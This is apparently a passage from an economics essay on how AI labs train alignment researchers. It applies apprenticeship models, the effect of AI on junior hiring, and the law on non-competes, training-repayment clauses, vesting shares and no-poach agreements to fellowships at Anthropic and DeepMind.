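The Conceptual Reasoning fellowship looks more like a way to buy expertise. Fellows have a doctorate or are close to one, and earn about as much as permanent researchers. Their work includes designing tests and training environments in their own subject for Claude, Anthropic's model. The company benefits from that work immediately, whether or not the fellow stays.

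The closest comparison for public benefit is Claude Corps, a program unrelated to alignment research. In *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026), Anthropic commits an initial $150 million to teach 1,000 people early in their careers to use Claude and pay them to work for American nonprofits for a year. This costs about $150,000 a person, slightly more than a research fellowship. Anthropic gains publicity and perhaps future customers, but the nonprofits get the work. Alignment fellows work on Anthropic's own research priorities, although the public also benefits when they publish.

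The Residency is the hardest to classify. Anthropic asked applicants to an earlier residency to be open to a permanent job if things went well. The new one is meant to prepare people for full-time AI research at Anthropic "or elsewhere", so Anthropic accepts that rivals may hire them. Residents are paid at staff rates, so they bear little of the cost through lost salary unless they earned more before.

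Anthropic says it runs the programme because AI research increasingly depends on framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing, which senior people in other quantitative fields often do well already. Contributors need the same skills to become research leads. A professor has spent many years acquiring them, mostly paid for by universities and public funders, and has a record anyone can examine. The lab only has to find out whether that judgement carries over to AI, and six weeks may be enough. Hiring such people costs far less than teaching contributors to lead, and if it works, labs will have even less reason to pay for that training.

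## Apprenticeship and the effect of AI on junior research work

Most Swiss apprentices do enough useful work to cover the cost of their training, and the same may be true of Anthropic's fellows. An apprentice accepts less than the work is worth in exchange for training. This allows people to train without having the money to pay for it, and it can also protect the employer from poaching. But apprenticeships require useful work that trainees can do, and AI now does a growing share of that work.

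### How to sell knowledge to someone with no money

*Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) studies an expert who can teach a novice valuable general skills. The novice has no savings, cannot borrow, and can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. Nobody can make them pay for it afterwards.

An expert profits most by teaching a novice enough for free to do useful work, then releasing the rest gradually. The novice keeps working for little or no pay because leaving would mean giving up the remaining lessons. The expert would get nothing by teaching everything in the first week, because the novice would have no reason to come back, or by insisting on payment first, because the novice can't yet earn anything.

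The expert earns a return on general training however hard other employers compete for trained people, so this doesn't depend on wage compression. A rival that hires the trainee once the training ends does the expert no harm, because the trainee has already paid for it in full.

### The 1/e rule

Suppose a fully trained research lead produces V = $500,000 a year, the skills never go out of date, and both the lab and the trainee discount future money at r = 10% a year. Let T be the length of the training in years and v(t) the trainee's yearly output after t years.

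A trainee who leaves after t years can earn v(t) a year from then on, which is worth v(t)/r, or ten times v(t). A trainee who stays earns nothing until year T and V a year after that. This is worth V/r when training ends, but less now because it is still T − t years away. The lab teaches just enough to make the two choices equally attractive:

v(t) = V × e^(−r(T − t))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Under this equation, the trainee's output grows at 10% a year until it reaches V. The trainee would leave early if the lab taught faster than this, and the lab would miss out on free work if it taught more slowly.

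The lab keeps everything the trainee produces during training. That output grows at the same rate at which the lab discounts it, so each year's work has the same value at the outset, V × e^(−rT). Over T years the lab receives

T × V × e^(−rT)

A longer apprenticeship gives the lab more years of free work, but the trainee has to start from a lower level, so each year brings in less. If the apprenticeship lasts T years and the discount rate is r, extra time raises the total at a proportional rate of 1/T, while the lower starting level reduces it at a rate of r. The total is highest when these rates are equal, at T = 1/r, which is ten years at a 10% discount rate. The trainee's output then starts at V/e, or about 37% of V.

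This derivation follows *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2017), which treats time as continuous. Garicano and Rayo use separate periods. With yearly periods and 10% interest, their formula makes ten and eleven years of payments equally profitable. The starting level is about 37% at any discount rate, but more patient people have longer apprenticeships, and at 5% training would take 20 years.

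In the example, the lab immediately teaches the trainee enough to produce $184,000 a year, and the trainee's output reaches $500,000 a year ten years later. If the lab had taught everything on the first day, the trainee's lifetime output would have been worth $5 million. Under the ten-year arrangement, the lab and the trainee each get about $1.84 million. The other $1.3 million is lost because the trainee spends ten years knowing less than the lab could have taught them.

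### Slow training as a form of undertraining

In this model, every trainee eventually learns everything, so the harm comes from delay. In a field with few mentors, delay does much the same damage as undertraining, because someone who could have become a lead after two years but has to wait ten has eight fewer years to mentor others.

The lab does not need ten years to recover its costs. If teaching cost $250,000, as in the running example, the lab could recover it from a little over six months of unpaid work by someone who was nearly fully trained. Everything the lab collects beyond that is profit. (Nobody acquires research taste that quickly, of course. The model lets experts pass on knowledge instantly, to isolate the delay that comes from money.)

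For this reason, Garicano and Rayo argue in an earlier version of their paper (2013) that limiting the length of apprenticeships would make experts teach faster. Malcomson and colleagues had recommended longer apprenticeships, with a subsidy for each one completed, because they worried that trainees would leave before the employer had recovered its costs. The right policy depends on whether slow teaching or early departure is the more serious problem, and for alignment researchers it is probably early departure.

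If there is only one expert, a trainee's savings go to the expert and don't speed up the trainee's learning. A trainee with $200,000 would pay all of it, and the expert can take up to $1.84 million, since that is what the trainee stands to gain from the arrangement. Savings do help when experts compete. In a simplified version with two rounds of teaching, each extra dollar a trainee brings raises their first-round output by r dollars, so if r is 0.1, an extra $100,000 would raise it by $10,000.

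In Fudenberg and Rayo's model, the expert chooses how hard the trainee works and demands too much. A beginner knows little, so much of the extra effort goes into menial tasks. One study they cite found that American surgical residents averaged 98 hours a week in hospital and spent about 20 of them on such tasks. If the expert also overworks the trainee on skilled tasks, the apprenticeship lasts less than 1/r years, because the trainee's extra work compensates the expert sooner.

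Rayo warns in Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Trainees Get Stuck with So Much Grunt Work?* (2018) that limiting only hours encourages hospitals to lengthen residencies. He recommends limiting both together.

### Why alignment fellowships last only a few months

Ten years is far longer than any training in alignment research. Under the formula, a five-year doctorate would be the most profitable length if the discount rate were 20%, and a four-month fellowship if it were 300%. Labs do not discount the future that heavily, so the fellowships must differ from the model in other ways.

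Alignment skills, however, go out of date. If a trainee's skills had a one-in-three chance of becoming worthless each year, the lab and the trainee would in effect discount the future at about 43% a year, and the best length for an apprenticeship would fall to 2.3 years.

The lab may also profit from the trainee's skills after training ends. In the 2013 paper, experts teach faster if they benefit from what the novice knows, and more slowly if they fear the novice as a competitor. If a lab gained 25 cents from each dollar of the trainee's output, even after the trainee had left, it would cut the training from ten years to eight. An alignment team might benefit in this way from safety research that its former fellows publish elsewhere.

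Training is also faster if the skills are worth less outside the lab. The researcher described three sections ago had training that was worth half as much to an employer with less computing power. If all of a trainee's knowledge lost half its value outside the lab, the apprenticeship would take five years. The lab would keep half of the researcher's output after the apprenticeship ended, so it would want to finish the training quickly.

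Competition from rival labs probably matters most. In Garicano and Rayo's model, experts compete for novices at the start, but novices never change teacher later. A half-trained alignment researcher can move to another lab that offers to finish the training sooner, and can learn a good deal from published papers in the meantime, so no lab has enough control over general research skills to ration them for ten years.

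The fellowships do not fit the model well, because fellows are well paid from the first week. Doctorates fit it better, since a student spends years on a low stipend, produces papers that also carry the supervisor's name, and leaves with skills any employer can use. But research projects and university rules also affect how long a doctorate takes, so its length is weak evidence that supervisors are holding knowledge back.

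The years after a contributor joins a lab may fit better still. A contributor who hopes to lead projects has a reason to stay even if a rival offers more money, and the lab can profit from that hope by granting independence slowly. Garicano and Rayo describe something similar at consulting firms, which move junior staff between clients and industries so that none becomes good enough at one thing to set up on their own. Their evidence is largely anecdotal, and there seems to be none about frontier labs. If labs do behave this way, they would be delaying training at the stage where undertraining already seemed most likely.

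### When AI can do the trainee's work

An apprenticeship fails if the trainee's work isn't valuable enough to pay for the training. Garicano describes this danger in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, using law firms as an example. A firm could charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts, which covered the associate's salary and training. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm has to pay for the training some other way, and its rivals can still hire the associate afterwards.

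But AI also makes experts more productive, which increases the gain from becoming one. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) combines the two effects in the "expertise leverage ratio", which compares the output of a fully trained person to that of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. In practice, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), a company would compare what a highly trained person produces with AI's help to what AI produces alone.

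If the ratio is above e, careers are guaranteed to be viable, meaning that apprenticeships are at least as profitable for the expert as they were before AI. This threshold comes from the 1/e rule, under which an expert would start a trainee at 1/e of full output even without AI. If AI alone produces less than that, the trainee is more useful than AI from the beginning, and training takes as long as before. If AI produces more, the trainee has to start at a higher level to be useful, which leaves the expert with less knowledge to sell and shortens the apprenticeship.

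The table uses the same steps as before, with the same 10% discount rate, and leaves out the cost of teaching. Below the threshold, training lasts for the natural logarithm of the ratio, divided by r, and the lab's return is that length of time multiplied by what AI produces alone.

| AI alone, per year | Trained lead with AI, per year | Ratio | Length of training | Lab's return |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
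| No AI | $500,000 | – | 10 years | $1,840,000 |
| $250,000 | $1,000,000 | 4 | 10 years | $3,680,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | 2 | 6.9 years | $3,470,000 |
| $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 | 1.8 years | $910,000 |
| $500,000 | $525,000 | 1.05 | 6 months | $240,000 |

With a ratio of 4, AI doubles the lab's return and leaves the length of training unchanged. With a ratio of 1.2, the lab's return is half what it was before AI. At 1.05, the return no longer covers a teaching cost of $250,000, so the lab stops training people.

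The ratio of 2 is below the threshold of e, yet the lab still earns much more than it did without AI, because a trained lead produces twice as much. So training collapses only when AI gets close to matching the trained expert, not as soon as the ratio drops below e. Until then, trainees who get a place are better off because they learn faster and start earning sooner.

The model unrealistically assumes that the expert brings the novice up to the starting level instantly and at no cost. A real newcomer could take years to get from nothing to a level above AI, and would produce nothing the lab needs during that time. This period gets longer as AI improves, and somebody has to pay for it. Rayo suggests to Kellogg Insight that universities could bring people up to that level, with more emphasis on general principles that help them direct AI and judge its output.

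### Learning from less able mentors

Garicano and Rayo look at one expert and one novice, while Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, studies who learns from whom across a whole economy. The knowledge at issue is tacit knowledge, such as research taste, which people cannot fully write down and others learn by working with them.

In Ide's model, each novice works for one expert and later becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. The best experts have more applicants than places. Novices would pay for a place, but they have no money, and wages cannot fall below zero.

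Suppose the best research lead in a field works with four juniors. AI then takes over half of the juniors' tasks, so the lead needs only two. The other two find jobs with a less able lead who previously could not afford staff. Total output rises, and all four juniors still have work. But in the next generation only two people, instead of four, have the best lead's judgement, and they have fewer juniors to pass it on to. Ide finds that automation can therefore slow growth and make people worse off overall, even if it destroys no junior jobs.

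AI may also reduce the time a project lead spends on supervision. If the lead could run three projects with two juniors on each, six people would learn from the lead, and automation would speed up the spread of knowledge. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the harmful effect better, perhaps because experts have limited attention. He has no direct data on where displaced juniors go, only reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

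Alignment fellowships pay well above zero, but the best ones still have far more applicants than places, and applicants cannot get in by offering to work for less. If labs took fewer juniors, some would probably train in nonprofit programmes instead, under less experienced mentors. Neither the number of people trained each year nor the number of fellowships would show that change.

### Junior hiring at Anthropic

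*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's own study from October, is the most detailed account of AI's effect on a frontier lab's hiring. It found that junior people's share of technical posts fell, while hiring managers came to care more about autonomy and judgement and less about technical expertise and the ability to carry out a plan.

Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, reports that since early 2025 the junior share of technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of all technical staff from 21% to 14%. Job adverts for juniors have fallen especially sharply since December 2025. In Anthropic's April 2026 survey of its managers, roughly one in three in machine learning and one in five in software said AI had led them to cut back on hiring.

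The number of junior staff can rise even as their share falls. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, while the technical share of its staff fell only from 61% to 56%. If those changes cover roughly the same period as the fall in the junior share, the number of junior technical staff rose by about 80%. To hire as many juniors as before, the company would have to recruit three times as many technical staff.

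The amount of work AI does has grown quickly. By August 2026, the AI agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour staff worked. In the research organisation the figure was 19, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. About 80% of the time in those sessions was spent waiting for a person to respond. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can do. Ide thought this same limit might stop AI from helping leads teach more people.

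People already hired may also be getting worse training on the job. In an earlier study of its staff, Anthropic found that people took questions to Claude that they would once have taken to a colleague. Some reported fewer chances for mentoring as a result, and one missed having juniors come with questions. If Claude answers routine questions well, mentors have more time for difficult ones. But a junior who asks a mentor about a bug may also hear why the experiment was a bad idea, which Claude may not tell them.

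Outside researchers questioned the motives behind the October study and its framing, according to a Guardian article relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). The Guardian noted that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November, and a company that sells AI agents benefits if people believe the agents can replace staff. The study compares the output of engineers who had adopted agents with that of engineers who had not, but it has no such comparison for hiring, so its case that AI caused the fall in junior hiring rests largely on timing and on what managers said. It also covers technical staff in general, so the figures for alignment teams could differ.

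### Remote work as another explanation

Many studies outside the labs have also linked AI to a fall in junior hiring. One study, cited in *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), found a 16% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler think such evidence may be misleading, because the jobs most exposed to AI are largely ones that people can do from home.

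Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. Separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of hires between less exposed and more exposed occupations. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they could not distinguish from zero.

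For example, construction carpenters rarely work from home, while financial analysts often do. By 2025, hiring for analyst jobs had shifted from junior to senior people by about one in 20 new hires, relative to hiring for carpenter jobs.

Remote work could have this effect because juniors are harder to supervise and learn less at a distance. In a study that Lambert and Schindler cite, software engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18% more feedback, and the youngest gained most. This is also a reason to doubt that a part-time online alignment programme can do much to develop research taste.

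These results weaken the claim that AI caused the general fall in junior hiring, but they are weaker evidence about frontier labs in 2026. Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025 and do not rule out large effects of AI. Remote work spread in 2020 and 2021, so it does not easily explain why Anthropic's adverts for juniors fell most sharply from December 2025, just as its staff were handing more work to agents. AI is the more likely cause at Anthropic, though the company's growth may also have increased its need for people who could work without supervision.

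### Which parts of alignment research AI can do

In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. For problems like these, AI's output alone may match or exceed what a trained person would add, so the expertise leverage ratio may be near or below 1. If so, a lab would not recover the cost of training someone to do this work by hand.

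Those failures were on tasks with a measure of success, which choosing what to work on lacks. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, random guessing would do as well about one time in 40. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored close to chance and one below it.

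The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. Even so, newer models did no better on it than older ones, while agents had become very good at running experiments. This suggests AI is replacing the contributor's work much faster than the research lead's. A lead who can direct dozens of agents may be worth far more than before, so the ratio for research leads could be well above e.

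That would make it more valuable to train leads, but it would also remove much of the work that has covered the cost of training contributors. For example, a fellow in Anthropic's fellowship costs about $80,000 over four months in stipend and mentoring, and the fellow's research may now be worth that much to the lab. If a staff researcher could get the same results from agents for an extra $30,000, including the time spent supervising them, the lab would value the fellow's research at only $30,000. It would have to justify the other $50,000 as training or recruitment, and the earlier doubts about rivals would apply to that sum.

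Fellows can use AI agents too, and one who directs them well may produce more than $80,000 worth of research. But this favours applicants who already have good judgement over those who would have developed it by running experiments for someone else.

Contributors seem to learn research taste partly by seeing which experiments fail and why. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the loss of such practice the "missing junior loop". It also suggests that AI could create realistic simulations in which people practise much faster than on the job. A junior alignment researcher might choose between proposals for projects that others have already finished, then find out what happened. They might make more of these decisions in a month than a contributor used to face in a year.

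Practice with simulated research choices would be cheap, and trainees could buy it without a lab's help. But the feedback is only as good as the record of past projects, and failed projects often go unpublished. Labs have many of the records of those failures and employ people who can explain them. A lab could test the idea by giving half of its fellows a month of simulated choices, then asking mentors to judge the projects all the fellows propose, without telling the mentors who had the practice.

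## Contracts that hold trainees or make them repay

If trainees' work no longer pays for their training, a lab can try to recover its investment by contract. Trainees in many occupations agree to contracts that bind them to stay, although the argument for undertraining assumes they cannot. Whether alignment researchers can do so depends largely on where they work, because California, home to Anthropic and OpenAI, forbids several contracts that are common elsewhere.

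### Four kinds of contract

A non-compete clause stops an employee from joining or starting a competing business for a set time after leaving. A repayment agreement requires an employee who leaves early to repay some or all of their training costs. Shares that vest belong to the employee only after a period of service. In a no-recruiting agreement, employers promise not to approach each other's staff.

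In the running example, a year of training costs $250,000. The lab keeps $100,000 a year while the researcher stays, but one in five researchers leaves for a rival at the end of each year, so the lab expects to get back only $244,000. The table shows how each contract might change that return. The assumptions are invented, except for the 30% collection rate, which comes from a large American trucking company.

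| Contract | Assumed effect | Lab's expected return | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---:|---|
| None | 20% leave each year | $244,000 | – |
| Unpaid non-compete | 10% leave each year | $271,000 | Researchers who would gain by moving, and rivals |
| Non-compete with six months' pay | 10% leave each year and receive $175,000 each | $238,000 | Mostly the lab |
| Repayment of the $250,000, falling to zero over three years | 20% leave each year and all repay | $291,000 | Leavers, or the rivals that hire them |
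| The same agreement, with 30% of debts collected | 20% leave each year | $258,000 | The leavers who pay, or their new employers |
| Shares worth $100,000 in place of first-year salary, vesting after three years | 20% leave each year and lose the shares | $280,000 | Leavers, or rivals that replace the shares |
| No-recruiting agreement | 5% leave each year, and pay rises by $50,000 instead of $100,000 | $428,000 | All researchers, through lower pay |

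All the contracts except the paid non-compete make the training worth providing. The no-recruiting agreement is the most profitable for the lab because it also holds down the pay of people who stay.

An unpaid non-compete can also hold down pay. A year out of work costs more for a trained researcher earning $350,000 than for an untrained one earning $250,000. Training therefore makes leaving more expensive, so the lab can give a smaller raise after training. This wage compression would push the lab's return above the $271,000 in the table.

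### Non-competes in California and Britain

*Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (California Legislature, 2024) voids non-competes in employment contracts "no matter how narrowly tailored", with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. Some California employers use them anyway. In a 2026 research review, the economist Evan Starr noted that the clauses affect people's behaviour even where courts will not enforce them.

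British courts enforce non-competes that protect a legitimate business interest and go no further than necessary. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, uses them. According to Heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, former employees said that six months was common and that senior researchers had agreed to a year. DeepMind keeps paying their salaries during this period, which resembles garden leave, in which an employee spends a long notice period at home on full pay.

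A salary paid during a noncompete does not fully make up for the time away. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quotes a former employee who asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" A researcher who misses a year of work on new models may also return with outdated skills.

Paying departing researchers not to work for competitors is an expensive way to protect spending on training. Six months' pay for the researcher in the example is $175,000, whereas the lab makes only $100,000 a year by keeping them. The non-compete clause would have to cut departures from 20% to about 8% a year for the lab to recover the cost of training. DeepMind therefore probably uses non-competes mainly to protect its research secrets rather than its spending on training.

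Britain may soon change its rules on non-compete clauses. A government working paper of November 2025 set out options ranging from a complete ban to a three-month limit for higher earners, as Mondaq's *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses* explains. The government accepted that non-competes can sometimes support investment in training, according to Lewis Silkin's *Options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025).

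On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on non-compete clauses and said that some companies had gone "too far" (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*). AI startups had pressed for such a law. In September, Inherent Labs, founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter signed by 20 founders, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026).

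The law's contents are still unclear. Tech.eu's *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups* (2026) described the plan as a ban, while the law firm Littler's *UK Government Promises Reform of Non-Compete Clauses* mentioned only restrictions. The Budget later in October gave employers little more detail, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. An earlier government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but never enacted it.

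Even a ban on non-competes might change little at DeepMind. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects employers to use garden leave instead, which would cost DeepMind no more than it already pays. The startups' letter also asked for an end to garden leave and long notice periods, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government will look at notice periods.

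### Whether non-competes lead to more training

The best evidence that non-competes encourage training comes from differences between American states. Starr (2015), in *Consider This*, compared occupations that appear in lawsuits over non-competes with those that do not, and checked whether the gap in training between them was wider in states that enforce the clauses more strictly. He estimated that if California adopted the law of Florida, the strictest state, workers in the occupations that appear in lawsuits would be at least 13.7% more likely to receive training from their employer. About 23% of these workers had received some in the past year, so roughly three more in every hundred would be trained.

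The published version, *Consider This* (Starr, 2019), reports 14% more training and 4% lower hourly pay in states that enforce non-competes to an average degree than in states that do not enforce them. Workers, including many who never receive any training, therefore seem to pay for at least part of the extra training. The survey does not record who had signed a non-compete, so these are average effects across workers who had and workers who hadn't.

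Some states enforce a non-compete only if the worker got something for signing it, such as higher pay, training or a promotion. Others enforce it even if the worker only kept their job, and in the working paper both training and pay were lower under that rule. Starr thinks that requiring employers to give something in return makes up for most workers not bargaining. In a survey he cites, only 10% had negotiated over their non-compete. Alignment researchers with several offers are better placed to ask for mentoring in exchange for signing.

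The clauses also stop people from moving to jobs where they would be more useful, so more training does not by itself justify them. *Optimal Regulation of Noncompete Contracts* (Shi, 2023) weighs the two effects. In Shi's model, an employer uses the non-compete to charge a fee for releasing the worker early, which the new employer in effect pays. Part of that fee is a return on the worker's training, so the clause reduces the poaching externality and the first employer invests more in training.

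The employer sets the fee too high. Suppose a researcher would produce $50,000 more at one rival and $200,000 more at another. The lab knows that one of them will make an offer but not which, and each is equally likely. A fee of $50,000 would bring in $50,000 whichever rival made the offer. A fee of $200,000 would be paid only half the time, but would bring in $100,000 on average. The lab therefore chooses the higher fee, and if the offer comes from the first rival, the researcher stays and the extra $50,000 of output is lost.

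Workers agree to these contracts because employers pay them more at the start. Shi examined the contracts of executives at listed American companies and found that 64% had a non-compete clause, which lasted 19 months on average. Executives with a clause started on about 13% higher pay than those without, but their pay then grew by about 1% a year less over the next ten years. The employer and the executive can both be satisfied with the contract even though it hurts future employers.

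In the states with the strictest enforcement, non-competes lowered the rate at which executives left by about 1.8 percentage points a year, from 8.5%. They had much less effect on investment: a 1% rise in the share of a firm's executives with non-competes was associated with only a 0.017% rise in its rate of investment in intangible assets, such as research. Shi fitted the model to these figures and calculated that the best rule would limit non-competes to a month and a half. A complete ban would do almost as well, and either would raise welfare by 2.25% in a state that fully enforced the clauses.

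This result conflicts with Moen and Rosén's less than it seems to. They find that trained workers may move too much when employers cannot commit to future pay. In Shi's model, employers can commit to future pay and they match outside offers, so most of the moves that a non-compete blocks are worth making.

A limit of a month and a half might be too short for alignment research. Shi's estimate of the best limit depends on how strongly investment responds to the clauses, and it uses data on corporate investment rather than hours of mentoring. If mentoring responded more strongly, the best limit would be longer. But moves between labs may also be unusually valuable in a field with so few experienced people, which would favor a shorter limit.

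Labs would still need to protect their secrets, but a confidentiality agreement may be enough. *Clause and Effect*, by Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, reports an experiment with two finance firms that randomly varied the terms of about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. All the contracts required confidentiality, but only some included a non-compete. Without a non-compete, movement between the firms was 36 to 52% higher, and workers earned 12 to 17% more from the two firms together. The experiment found no sign that more secrets leaked. But a freelance recruiter knows far fewer valuable secrets than someone who has trained a frontier model, so DeepMind could reasonably doubt that the result applies to it.

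### Repayment on leaving

A repayment agreement restricts where trainees can work less than a contract that holds them at the lab. It also makes training available to people who can't afford it, since the lab pays in advance and trainees owe something only if they leave early.

*Training Contracts, Employee Turnover, and the Returns from Firm-Sponsored General Training* (Hoffman and Burks, 2017) studies a large American trucking company that taught thousands of beginners a year to drive heavy trucks. The course took two or three weeks and cost several thousand dollars at private schools. The company provided it free at first, but in 2002 began to charge new drivers $3,500 to $4,000 if they left within 12 months. A later contract lasted 18 months, with a penalty that started at about $5,000 and fell by about $65 a week.

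The company introduced the contracts at different training schools at different times, partly because some states took longer to approve them. Hoffman and Burks could therefore compare drivers who joined at the same time under different terms. Each contract reduced quitting by about 15%. Under the 12-month contract, the effect was strongest late in the year, and quitting rose once the penalty ended. The contracts did not seem to attract better drivers, so the penalties themselves probably kept people in their jobs.

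Hoffman and Burks estimated, using a model of drivers' decisions, that the 12-month contract raised the company's profit per driver by about $1,800, from $3,123 to $4,907. It lowered drivers' welfare, measured in dollars, by an estimated $3,100 per driver, from $57,933 to $54,840. They warn that the combined effect on the company and drivers depends heavily on the model's assumptions, and that companies might train fewer people without such contracts. This company, though, was already training drivers on a large scale before it introduced them.

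The penalties probably fell mainly on drivers who had found that the job did not suit them, not on those hired by rivals. In a survey of drivers who left, only 12% had gone to another long-haul trucking job, while 48% had left trucking or were unemployed.

An alignment researcher's new employer would be more likely to pay the debt. A rival that hires the researcher in the example after one year expects to make $200,000 from the training over the next two years. It could pay the $167,000 the researcher would owe and still gain $33,000. The original lab would recover its money and the researcher would lose nothing, much as if the two labs had shared the cost of training.

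A far smaller debt would be enough to get the lab to provide the training. The lab is $6,000 short of breaking even on each researcher it trains, and one in five leaves after the first year, so it needs each leaver to repay $30,000. If it could collect only 30% of what people owed, as the trucking company did, it would have to set the debt at $100,000.

But a researcher who left for a university, or for no job at all, would probably have to cover the repayment themselves. A contributor who was promised mentoring in how to lead, but was given routine work instead, would also have to stay or pay for training they never received.

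California now forbids most agreements of this kind. *Assembly Bill No. 692* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to contracts made on or after 1 January 2026. An employer may not make workers repay a debt because they leave, or charge them the cost of replacing them. Workers can sue for their losses or $5,000 each, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The law's definition of a worker includes people on training programmes, so it appears to protect fellows as well as staff. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, according to the law firm Proskauer.

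The bill has five exceptions. Two have little to do with training at a lab: government schemes that repay or forgive loans, and contracts for housing. The others are:

- **Degrees.** An employer can reclaim tuition fees for a degree from an accredited outside institution, if the job does not require the degree. The amount must fall in proportion to time served, and someone the employer dismisses owes nothing unless it was for misconduct.
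- **Apprenticeships.** The ban does not cover contracts for apprenticeship programmes that the state's Division of Apprenticeship Standards has approved.
- **Signing bonuses.** An employer can reclaim part of a bonus paid at the start of a job if the worker chooses to leave, or loses the job for misconduct, within two years. It must charge no interest, allow at least five business days for legal advice and offer to pay the bonus at the end of the period instead.

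None of these exceptions easily fits the year a contributor spends learning to lead. The training does not lead to a degree, and the contributor already works at the lab, so it is too late for a signing bonus. The apprenticeship exception is more promising because the bill does not limit it to particular occupations, but the state would have to approve the lab's programme.

### Shares that vest

Shares that vest over time work much like a repayment agreement, but the lab does not have to collect a debt. Suppose the lab pays $100,000 of the trainee's first-year salary in shares that vest after three years. In the example, 36% of researchers leave before then, so the lab expects to keep $36,000 worth. The trainee has a 64% chance of receiving the shares and should value them at about $64,000. The trainee in effect contributes $36,000 to the cost of the training, as trainees should under Becker's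 theory, without needing any cash.

Here the shares replace pay during the training year, whereas in the earlier case researchers had the same unvested shares whether or not the lab trained them. The lab could also lose on the shares. If they rose tenfold, it would have given up $1 million of stock for every trainee who stayed, and a trainee about to leave would have a much stronger reason to wait.

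Proskauer writes that it is unclear how far the new California law applies to shares that employees forfeit or have to return. Taking back shares an employee already owns is closer to a penalty for leaving than withholding unvested shares. Until courts settle the point, vesting is probably the safest way for a Californian lab to tie part of a trainee's pay to staying.

When a rival compensates a researcher for shares lost by leaving, the money goes to the researcher, whereas a debt is repaid to the old lab. But the old lab still keeps the lost shares.

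### Agreements between labs

In the best-known case about no-recruiting agreements, the US Department of Justice sued Google (DeepMind's parent company), Adobe, Apple, Intel, Intuit and Pixar in September 2010. Pairs of these companies had agreed not to cold-call each other's employees. The department argued that this reduced competition for skilled staff and was broader than the companies' joint projects required. The companies settled and promised not to make such agreements for five years.

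Employees then sued for lost pay. In 2015 a court approved a $415 million settlement by Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel. It covered about 64,000 people, which works out at roughly $6,500 each before legal costs.

Such an agreement would be especially powerful among frontier labs because there are so few of them. Three companies could remove most of the outside offers that now push up researchers' pay. In the example, the trainee would receive $150,000 over three years instead of $300,000. The labs would not need the trainee's consent, whereas the executives in Shi's study received higher starting pay in return for signing a non-compete.

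Much of the labs' gain would also come from saving money on people they had never trained, which would give them no reason to train anyone. California's ban on restraints applies even when the person restrained did not sign the contract, so it seems to cover these agreements. Federal authorities have said since 2016 that they may prosecute plain no-recruiting agreements as crimes.

### The value of being able to leave

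Starr's working paper links part of the growing opposition to non-competes to law professor Ronald Gilson's 1999 argument that California's ban had helped Silicon Valley grow. Engineers who changed jobs took practical knowledge with them, so each company lost some of the return on its own discoveries but gained from those of other companies. Gilson contrasted Silicon Valley with the technology companies along Route 128 near Boston, where courts enforced non-competes and people changed jobs less often.

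Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested part of the argument in 2006 and found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Mobility was similarly high in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that state law played some part. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed employers no more often than people elsewhere. The study also did not measure how much employers learned from the people they hired.

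Letting alignment researchers change employers freely is attractive in large part because it spreads their methods, such as a good way to test for deception. The same freedom also spreads ways of making models more capable, which may concern people who want AI to develop more slowly. If labs used contracts to hold only the alignment researchers they had trained, they would slow the spread of safety methods but not of methods that make models more capable.

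Staff who are free to leave can also quit in protest. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic's pretraining team in September 2026, warning that the labs were "gambling with our lives", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he gave up all his shares, since he had been there four months and they vest only after six. He said he had not seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners.

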